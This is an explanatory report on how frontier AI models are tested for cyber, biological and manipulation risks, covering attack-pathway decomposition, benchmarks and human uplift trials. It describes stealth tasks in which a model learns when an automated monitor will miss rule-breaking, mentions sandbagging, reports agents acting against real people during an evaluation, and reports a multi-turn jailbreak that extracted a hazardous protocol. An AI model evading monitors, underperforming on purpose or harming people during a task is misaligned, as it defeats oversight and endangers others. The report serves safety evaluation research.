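The paper also proposed a "cost differential score", which would convert test results into the money a model saves an attacker. The published results are success rates and a chart of the phases where costs might fall, so estimating the savings from them still takes a good deal of judgement.

### What happened to the 50 challenges

The 12 hard challenges were a useful test for less than a year. Google's Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of them, and their successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 in November 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google had prepared a second set of 13 challenges, which simulate whole multi-stage attacks and cover all seven types of attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, so Google judged that the model had passed its alert threshold but not the critical level.

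Models have improved again since then, as GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy shows. Testing the strongest models on the original 50 challenges would now reveal little, except perhaps that they can pass. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do.

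The order of strengths has changed too. Gemini 2.0 Flash was best at hiding and worst at exploiting flaws, while in Irregular's tests Astra was much better at exploiting flaws than at hiding. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests differ, but it is a good reason to redo the bottleneck analysis for each generation of models.

### A pathway with no human attacker

When the AI system is the threat actor, there are no police files or breach reports to draw a list of steps from, so Google started from three ways in which a model working inside a company could do severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research or corrupting decisions. It concluded that a model would need two capabilities for all three. These were stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that the model understands its own setup and can use that understanding.

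Each ability is tested with a set of small tasks. In one of 11 awareness tasks, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, but its assignment needs a longer answer. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing its own settings. In one of four stealth tasks, the model works in customer support under rules that slow it down, and an automated system occasionally checks whether it follows them. To get the highest score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules when the checks won't catch it.

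An early version of Gemini 3 Pro, given 50 attempts at each task, solved three of the awareness tasks and one of the stealth tasks. Google argued that a model with such weak skills was very unlikely to cause severe harm by deception, even though outside testers had found it quite prone to deceive in limited circumstances.

This argument is efficient because failure at one necessary skill blocks all three kinds of sabotage. But it depends on the skill being necessary, and a model needs stealth only if somebody is watching. A model with poor stealth could go undetected for a long time in the parts of Anthropic's internal traffic that its monitors rarely check. A model that is very good at hiding could also hide that ability when tested. In its assessment of weapons risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate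 underperformance.

### How finely to cut

A designer can test whether a model can write malicious code or, more narrowly, whether it can write code that gets past the three most common security products. The narrower test is more useful to someone deciding which product to buy. It is also usually cheap to run and shows which skill a model lacks.

Dividing a pathway too finely can hide a bottleneck. If attackers complete a step 5% of the time and designers divide it into three equally hard, independent parts, attackers complete each part 37% of the time, and none looks especially hard. The cost rule has the same weakness. Weaponisation accounts for 36% of the cost of an average attack, but if designers split it into four equal parts, each accounts for 9% and none meets the 10% threshold. Designers should therefore find the bottleneck before subdividing it.

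Dividing a pathway into more skills also leaves fewer tasks to test each one. Suppose a suite has 50 tasks and the model succeeds at 20% of tasks of every kind. If the designers divide the tasks among ten skills, with five each, the model has a 33% chance of scoring zero on any given skill, so about three of the ten skills will probably look absent when they aren't. With five skills and ten tasks each, that chance falls to 11%.

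Long tasks can hide partial progress. A model that completes nine stages of a simulated attack and fails at the tenth scores the same as one that never got started, unless the designers award points at checkpoints. Gemini 3 Pro's 0 out of 13 would be much more informative if we knew how far it got. Long tasks can also reveal abilities that short ones miss. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes tests ranging from single puzzles to simulated networks, in which Claude Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at changing its approach when it got stuck.

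Gekker and colleagues recommend a mix of test sizes, with some overlap so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the conclusion. Specialists disagree about whether a model that passes tests of all the parts can carry out the whole pathway. A natural place to divide the pathway is wherever an attacker could hand the work to somebody else, such as by buying stolen passwords instead of stealing them. If the attacker can buy the result of a step cheaply, a model's skill at that step matters less.

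### Testing the model or a person using it

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the model on its own, although most of the attackers they studied were people using AI as an assistant. Google reasons that AI lowers the cost of an attack by automating parts of it, so the share of the work a model can do unaided is a reasonable proxy for how much it lowers that cost.

Testing the model alone probably underestimates how much it would help a skilled person. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed because it typed a wrong option or invented a parameter, mistakes that an experienced hacker would fix in seconds. For an AI system acting by itself, such failures count in full. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest matching the score to the threat. They would give credit for finishing the whole task if the concern is an autonomous model, and for each sub-task if the concern is a person who can do the rest.

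For novices, the error can be in the opposite direction. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro's chemical and biological knowledge found that the model saved technically trained users time but gave less trained users minimal help, and sometimes made them worse off.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Google had experts play the attacker through each stage of a scenario and compare what they got from the model with a prepared answer based on the internet alone. This measures the information an expert could extract, so it is weaker evidence of what a novice could extract.

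Some abilities, such as manipulation, can only be tested by measuring their effect on people. Google recruited 610 participants, who either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. It then measured changes in their opinions and in their willingness to donate or sign a petition. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the trial with real people found no significant difference in how well the two models persuaded, though both did better than the flashcards on most measures. If Google had counted only manipulative techniques, it would have reported a rise in danger that the trial didn't find.

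### Tools and attempts

A model should have the tools that the attacker in the scenario would have, which usually include internet access. But if a test is about finding new flaws, a model that can search the web may find a published account of the flaw, and the test then measures its ability to look things up. If the designers cut off the internet, the test no longer represents a realistic attacker. Gekker and colleagues don't offer a general solution. New challenges with no published answers help until somebody publishes the answers.

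Safety concerns now favor cutting off internet access during tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company has restricted network and tool access for its more capable models, tested them in isolated environments and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Few people would object after the Hugging Face break-in. But a tightly confined model may score lower than it would if a thief ran it without those restrictions, so evaluators should report the restrictions along with the score.

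The number of attempts also matters. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 tries at each challenge, depending on its difficulty, and counted the challenge as solved if any try succeeded. A model with an independent 1% chance of success on each try would pass 10% of the time with 10 tries and 87% of the time with 200. This rule suits a threat model where the attacker can practise privately on a copy of the target, but it is too generous where the first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

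### Keeping the difficulty while removing the danger

Designers usually make a task safe by replacing the target, as with the 20 invented companies, or the harmful material. It is disputed whether the replacement still measures what stops real attackers, but some mistakes are easy to spot. Several evaluators have measured dangerous cyber capabilities with problems from CSAW, a well-known student hacking contest. One of those problems, finding a path through a maze, is safe because it has almost nothing to do with hacking.

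Real attacks are often hard because the target is surrounded by irrelevant or confusing detail. Gekker and colleagues suggest adding false leads, such as variable names that refer to an unrelated encryption standard, and changing details at random between runs to check that the model hasn't memorised one solution. Some evaluators rate a challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, but this can mislead, since a code-breaking puzzle can take hours simply because a computer has to try every key.

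Tests with planted flaws are repeatable, but they are limited to attacks that somebody has already thought of, because the designers know that a solution exists and often what it is. Testing models on real software removes this limit but makes them hard to compare. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tries to make open-ended tests comparable. The model attacks a real system inside a controlled environment, and every run starts from the same configuration with the same objective, but the model can choose its own route.

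When a test leaves the route open, a model can find a shortcut that the designers did not intend. Gemini 3 Pro did this in two of the 11 hard challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. This was sensible, since a real attacker would also take the shortcut, but the experts could not have made that decision from the score alone.

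### FUSE, a suite with interchangeable parts

Designing tests this way for every threat is slow. In September 2026, Jin, Zhang and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed a reusable alternative in *FUSE*. *FUSE* divides misuse into the same three stages for every subject: what hazardous knowledge a model has, how well it resists a persistent adversary, and how usable its answers are once it complies. To cover a new danger, evaluators supply a bank of multiple-choice questions, a set of adversarial scenarios, a set of open-ended questions and a scoring guide.

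In the second stage of a test of 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, another AI model put five rounds of increasing pressure on the target. DeepSeek-V4-Pro first refused one hazardous request outright but had given a complete protocol by the fifth round, so a test with a single question would have rated it safe.

Results often differed between stages. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but Opus 4 scored 90 out of 100 for resistance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60. Much of that lead may come from a filter outside the model, because Opus 4 returned an empty reply in 68% of turns and FUSE counts empty replies as refusals. In the 76 conversations with no empty replies, Opus 4 averaged 69 for resistance.

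For the third stage, Jin and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model answers by the severity of its answers, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Requests answered | Severity of answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 75.7 | 58.3 |

The first two models have nearly the same total, but for different reasons. Opus 4.5 looks safest, but it explicitly refused only 3.5% of the time, and its other non-answers were empty replies. If those empty replies had been as severe as its other answers, its total would be 73.

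GPT-4o-mini, an older AI model, graded the answers. It ranked them in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but its severity scores were 18 points higher, so Jin and colleagues use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

Unlike many tests, FUSE specifies its adversary and its exclusions. The adversary has general scientific literacy and access to a commercial model, but no expertise or laboratory. FUSE excludes attacks on a model's training, attacks through connected software, images and other media, AI agents that work alone for long periods, cooperation between several agents, and anything that happens in the physical world. A regulator therefore can't use it to rank models by how dangerous they would be in the hands of a trained team, or as agents.

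The fixed structure also has a drawback. Because every subject gets the same three stages, nobody has to work out which step limits an attacker, and a module can be complete without testing that step. Of the 3,773 questions in the chemistry and biology bank, only 304 concern specific hazards, and the rest are ordinary science. In a small cyber trial, all three models answered more than 98% of the knowledge questions correctly, so that stage could not distinguish between them.

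## Does passing every part mean a model can do the whole?

Most tests cover one step or one skill, so evaluators have to infer from the parts how a model would do on a whole attack. This inference is much more reliable when a model fails one part than when it passes them all.

If a model gets through a necessary step in only 5% of runs, it can't get through the whole pathway in more than 5% of runs, whether or not the steps are independent. But some steps only seem necessary, because an attacker can buy the result, hand the work to an accomplice or take another route. GPT-6 Astra did poorly at evasion in Irregular's tests but still took over the Zero Energy network, where no people were watching.

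A model that passes every part may still fail the whole. Suppose a model completes each of ten steps 90% of the time. It completes the whole pathway 90% of the time if its errors all fall in the same runs, but never completes it if each error falls in a different run, because then every run contains an error. The ten scores are therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 90% on the whole pathway. At 99% per step, the range narrows to between 90% and 99%. Tests of parts can therefore show that a model can do the whole, but only if it almost never fails a part and does the parts as well in sequence as it did separately.

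### Ten steps at 90%

If the ten steps are independent and a model has a 90% chance of passing each one, it has a 35% chance of completing all ten. If it can retry each step once, its chance at each step rises to 99% and its chance of completing all ten rises to 90%. Compounding errors are therefore a weak reason to dismiss a model that can check its own work.

A retry helps only if the model notices the error. A hacker usually learns immediately whether a password worked, but a biologist may not learn for weeks that an early step went wrong, and someone writing a plan gets no feedback.

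| Ten steps, each 90% reliable | Whole pathway succeeds |
|---|---|
| No retries | 35% |
| One retry, every error noticed | 90% |
| One retry, half the errors noticed | 57% |
| One retry, every error noticed, 3% lost at each handover | 69% |
| One retry, half the errors noticed, 3% lost at each handover | 43% |
| All errors have the same cause, with or without retries | 90% |

The handover rows cover errors that the model carries from one step to the next, which tests of separate parts leave out. An evaluator who tests step six gives the model a correct result from step five. In a real sequence, the model starts from its own earlier output, which may include a wrong number or omit a limit the user set hours before.

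The last row assumes that in one run in ten the model starts with a false belief about its target that makes every step fail, and that it makes no other mistakes. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time, and the whole task does too, which is far above 35%. But retrying doesn't help, because the model repeats the same mistake. When errors share a cause, multiplying the step scores underestimates the chance that the first attempt succeeds and overestimates how much retrying helps.

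Google counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which makes results on the parts look even better. A model that succeeds in 40% of attempts passes a five-attempt test 92% of the time. If a task had ten such steps, the model would finish it about once in 10,000 runs with one attempt at each step, and 45% of the time with five attempts at each and a reliable way to recognise success.

### Plans with a fatal step

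Nobody can safely carry out a whole biological attack as a test, so evaluators have people write a plan for one. A RAND trial run in 2023 and published in 2024 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. In Anthropic's two-day trial from 2025, described earlier, people using Claude Opus 4 far outscored the control group, though each group had only eight to ten people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the change in results to better models.

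Every plan in Anthropic's trial still contained critical failures, which an average score can easily hide. On a rubric with ten equally weighted sections, a plan that gets an essential step wrong could score zero on that section and full marks on the other nine. It would average 90%, yet it will fail if anyone follows it. A plan that scores 60% on every section because it is vague throughout might work for someone who can supply the details.

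The virus-protocol trial described earlier avoids this problem because graders count fatal errors separately. When Anthropic ran it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, graders used a 96-point rubric and also checked 18 points where an error would guarantee failure. The 12 biologists who used the model made an average of 4.3 fatal errors each, the best protocol contained two, and nobody produced a complete one. The same model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated tests of designing similar work from end to end, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

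If errors at the 18 points are independent and equally likely, an average of 4.3 errors per protocol means that fewer than one protocol in 100 would have none. At Anthropic's threshold of 1.8, about one in seven would have none, so the threshold is less strict than it looks. However, an attacker with seven protocols would still have to find out which one was correct, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol is hard to carry out in a laboratory.

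In a later trial, five teams of three used Claude Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack, and Anthropic reports that every plan had at least one critical gap. Reviewers of the model's chemistry and biology work found faults that closely match the table. The model lost track of constraints over long sessions and underestimated how laboratory failures accumulate. It stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, so users could catch the errors only by redoing the calculations. It often noticed a flaw in a request and went ahead anyway. All five teams also chose the same broad class of agent, so they would share any mistake in that choice.

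A narrower test isolates the problem of joining parts. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models could design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Every model could meet one requirement or the other, but none could meet both at once, so two separate tests would have recorded two passes. By June 2026, Mythos 5 met both requirements for two of ten pathogens, against at least one screening method.

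### Whole attacks on simulated networks

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test a model on the whole operation and compare the result with its results on the parts. AISI tests the parts with self-contained tasks, rated by how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly this length was doubling: every 8 months as of November 2025, and every 4.7 months as of February 2026.

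Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the suite could no longer measure the model's limit.

The same models were much less reliable on whole attacks. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, is an undefended company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. On a second range, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10.

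If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 60% success rate would need 98.4% reliability per step, and a 30% rate would need 96.3%. Ten attempts at a single step would give the first model a perfect score 85% of the time and the second 69% of the time, so step tests would often show no difference between two models when one finishes twice as many attacks. (Ten runs of the whole range are also too few to be sure that Mythos Preview is really better than GPT-5.5.)

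Other comparisons show the same pattern. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single challenges at least once but averaged 59% on scenarios that require a full attack, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that automatically links environments with one flaw each into 1,148 larger networks, which cover 287 different attack chains. In its tests, models were substantially better at breaking in than at continuing from machine to machine. The linking often failed, and only 62.4% of the assembled networks passed a check that the attack worked from start to finish.

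Open-weight models also do better on parts than on whole operations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on ranges. On one range, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could mean either that the next step was too hard or that the model could not keep a long operation going. Evaluators could tell which by starting a fresh run at step 11 with the earlier work already done. If the model then gets through, the length of the operation was the problem.

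On some ranges, models can now complete the whole attack as well as its parts. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy range, and Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the part that held the fictional company's research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools. These behaviours, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, let a model notice an error and try again.

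Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The network was also simpler than most real ones, with no cloud services, no real users and no buildup of old systems. The setup error mentioned earlier let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they could skip a step AISI had meant to include.

Even so, the result bears directly on OpenAI's Critical threshold, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out a new attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. No set of scores on single skills could establish that a model can do this, because it has to complete the whole attack. Constantin reports that OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and that AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models.

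Realistic simulations have become harder to run safely. AISI gave agents internet access in one evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says most testing could resume from October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

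### Filling the gaps

An attacker who gets stuck can ask someone for help, and AISI did not measure how much a person could improve the models' results in Zero Energy. A person can fill a gap in a model's abilities if they can notice the missing step and do it. With Mythos Preview, as later with Mythos 5.1, specialists arrived at largely feasible scenarios. But ten biologists with doctorates and no background in weapons or defence produced no plan that graders judged both likely to succeed and much improved by the model.

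The protocol trial supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview work alone with extra tools, it made 4.0 fatal errors on average, about as many as the biologists who used it, so the biologists evidently corrected few of its mistakes. Several specialists thought the model helped most in the areas they knew least, and one of them cautioned that people are also worst at spotting errors in those areas.

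The generalists who did well in the crop-defence exercise each had a partner who knew how to question a model, so that skill may make up for some missing knowledge of the subject.

CSIS recommends that evaluators measure which human interventions a model still needs. For example, when a model gets stuck, they could give it standard hints and report how many it needed and of what kind. The kind matters because far more people can correct a mistyped command than redesign a plan.

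Needing human help also limits how many targets an attacker can pursue. When the AI Security Institute used models to look for attacks on its own systems, one model found a multi-step attack for under £150. But when models searched the source code for flaws, the institute's most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise, which made this the most labour-intensive method it tried. A criminal could do that much work for one valuable target but not for thousands of small ones.

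Software can sometimes join the parts for a model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, which is software that runs a model and gives it tools, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Evaluators who use a basic harness may therefore be measuring a weakness that an attacker could remove in an afternoon. Anthropic likewise expects better prompts and harnesses to fix Mythos 5's tendency to lose track of constraints.

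Several models can make up for one another's weaknesses if those weaknesses differ and a person or program can tell when to switch between them. Suppose model A completes nine of ten steps 99% of the time but the seventh only 2% of the time, while model B completes the seventh 90% of the time and the others 80%. Alone, A finishes 2% of attacks and B finishes 12%. An attacker who uses B for the seventh step and A for the rest finishes 82%, minus any losses from the two extra handovers. A second model can also check the first one's work, but this helps much less if both learned the same mistake from similar training data. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about testing one model at a time applies here, since each developer would see a model that fails at least seven attacks in eight.

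## Do proxy tasks measure what really stops attackers?

A proxy task is useful only if it is hard for the same reason as the real step. Specialists argue about this most in biology, where most tests use written questions but an attacker would have to do much of the work by hand.

Sceptics argue that people who try to make biological weapons fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill, equipment, materials and the chance to test and correct their work. In their view, a written test measures none of these, and an AI model that only produces text can't supply them. They conclude that a high score is very weak evidence of danger.

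Written tests could also miss a danger if the sceptics are right about what stops attackers but wrong that models can't help with it. A multiple-choice exam would not measure a model's ability to coach someone through a delicate procedure by watching a video of their hands.

### Can hands-on skill be put into words?

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory, which comes from practice. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know part of the work. An AI model trained on enough papers, manuals and forum posts may well supply the judgement that experts seldom write down, but a novice would still have to practise to gain muscle memory.

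Brent and McKelvey argue that evaluators can break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, and that an AI model might be able to give useful written guidance on them. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio add that people overrate the importance of muscle memory. They estimate that a beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and that learning to run a whole protocol in order takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years, but they think the simplest route to misuse doesn't require that skill. They note that 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and that American universities awarded roughly 131,500 biology degrees in 2022.

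These numbers show that a great many people can learn laboratory skills. They are weaker evidence about a person working alone, because students have teachers, and much of a teacher's job is to spot mistakes that students can't see. The two sides disagree mostly about whether an AI model can spot those mistakes.

### Equipment, materials and trial and error

No written test can measure whether somebody has a laboratory, and Ho and Berg thought that developers' tests covered access to equipment marginally at best. One reply is that quite a lot of people already have such access. A better reply is that a test only needs to measure the obstacles that an AI model could lower, since the threat model can include the others as separate steps, as Righetti's does.

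The need for repeated physical testing is harder to dismiss. Ho and Berg quote a critic, Norwood, who argues that every design must be tested in the real world and that many projects get stuck at that stage. AI models may shorten it by explaining why an experiment failed. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts scored 44% on troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. But an exam question already includes a description of the problem, whereas a person at the bench has to notice the problem and describe it properly. Laboratories run by AI agents may eventually take over some of that work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, by the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026), discusses one in Shanghai.

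### What developers were testing in 2025

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI. Benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions that a computer can grade, made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as they could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

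The benchmarks that came up most often were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg thought WMDP often resembled a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols, though a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Both benchmarks had largely saturated, with models scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could barely distinguish between them. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed around practical troubleshooting, was much more informative. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities.

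Developers explained very little about their other tests. Anthropic, for instance, treated a fivefold improvement over the control group in its planning trial as a sign of significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be a score of 125%. Anthropic had not published the scoring guide that might have explained this. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous information away from attackers, but doubted that this explained all the missing detail.

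They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI models let amateurs make biological weapons, largely because the tests could show little either way. The danger was plausible and nobody could rule it out, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in switching on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Part of this account is out of date. xAI now says that its strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer give useful information, though some hard ones still do. Recent models have improved most on hard tasks that may matter for real risks. Outsiders still learn little about how developers set their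 thresholds, as Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2 shows. The biggest change is that researchers have now run a large laboratory trial, which Ho and Berg thought was probably necessary to answer the sceptics.

### Novices at the computer and at the bench

In AISI's protocol-writing study, described earlier, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success that the internet-only group had (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in success rate depends on how often the internet-only group succeeded. Odds 4.7 times as high would raise a 5% success rate to about 20%, or a 50% rate to about 82%.

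AISI rates protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that an essential component is missing. It had a selection of protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the ratings made sense. This links the ratings to physical work, but a feasible protocol still needs someone who can follow it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gain across a set of computer-based tests. Novices with AI raised their average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet and an average of 22.1% for virologists tested in their own specialities. The novices with AI outscored the virologists, but few people would conclude that they had become better virologists.

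*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial in full. The participants, mostly undergraduates from around Boston, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked independently for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

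Participants got a goal, an equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no training in the techniques. They could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks are a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Completed | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
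| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell growing, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant.

This result seems to support people who distrust written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs Righetti, a senior author of the trial. Yet access to o3 and similar models made no measurable difference to whether novices finished the core tasks. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish them, so they overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated how much the AI would help.

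However, nine successes in total can't show very much. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed roughly 350 people in each group. The confidence interval includes a completion rate of about 17% with AI, which would be a gain of nearly 11 percentage points, slightly more than Righetti's Lab Coach threshold requires.

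The AI group also got further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models don't have a very large effect on novices with eight weeks to work, but it provides little evidence about whether they have a modest one.

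The study was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying their own products through the whole sequence. But they couldn't study at home, and they had at most eight weeks.

### Where the novices went wrong

More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, many more than the researchers had expected. This had looked like the task that would depend most on tacit knowledge, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view that novices can pick up basic technique quickly.

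Assembling DNA was much harder, and part of that task needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method of joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the correct materials, and 12 of them succeeded. That made it look as though the others had failed at the hands-on work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from the participants' laboratory notebooks that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND). Only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

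If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task, twice as many as actually finished. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, the trial supports the sceptics' doubts about test scores better than it supports their explanation, because many novices failed at a step done on a computer, where a better model could have helped them.

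Written tests had not predicted this. Hong and colleagues chose the AI models partly for their high scores on cloning questions, which test the same kind of DNA assembly. Multiple-choice questions supply the relevant facts, but a novice using a model has to work out which facts it needs. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. Many models scored near 80% when asked which software suited a biological task, but all seven did worse on questions set in a realistic scenario, even after allowing for refusals.

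A better written test could have caught the weakness. When AISI had models design similar pieces of DNA on a computer from start to finish, the models could retrieve the right sequences but struggled to join them in the right order.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) gives some reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in that test, produced an acceptable plan for a cloning experiment 27% of the time. It solved 36 of 50 tasks when given ten attempts at each, but its failed plans looked complete and well reasoned. Only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the errors, so the extra attempts are of little use to a novice who can't pick out the good plan.

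That would also explain why people with some training might gain more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the laboratory trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped participants grow cells, but the researchers had recruited novices, so the trial was a weak test of the idea.

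### How much is a low score worth?

An easy written test, like the one McCaslin and colleagues imagine, is better at ruling a capability out than at ruling it in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in five can coach a novice through laboratory work. Of those, 99% pass a written test, and so do half of the models that can't.

Now suppose that poor elicitation makes 30% of the models that should have passed fail instead.

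| | Good elicitation | Poor elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the model can coach, before the test | 20% | 20% |
| Chance after a low score | 0.5% | 11% |
| Chance after a high score | 33% | 33% |

A low score is nearly conclusive if elicitation is good, but poor elicitation makes the risk remaining after a low score about 20 times as large. Poor elicitation has no effect on what a high score means, so the advantage of low scores depends entirely on the quality of elicitation.

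There is plenty of evidence that evaluators' effort affects scores. In cybersecurity, AISI spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools around one model and raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. Refusals can also lower scores. Lee and colleagues found that the leading closed models often refused questions about risky biological subjects, or that filters blocked the questions.

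People can also fail to get a model's best help. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model, although a picture can show a problem that a novice can't describe. AISI says that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task. Heavier users may also be more motivated, so neither result shows how much users would gain from better training.

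According to METR's account of the trial, benchmarks alone could no longer rule out danger once models began to outscore experts. Trials with people can provide the missing evidence, but a trial that finds no effect is weaker evidence against danger than it appears, because the participants may have used the model badly.

### Ranking the evidence

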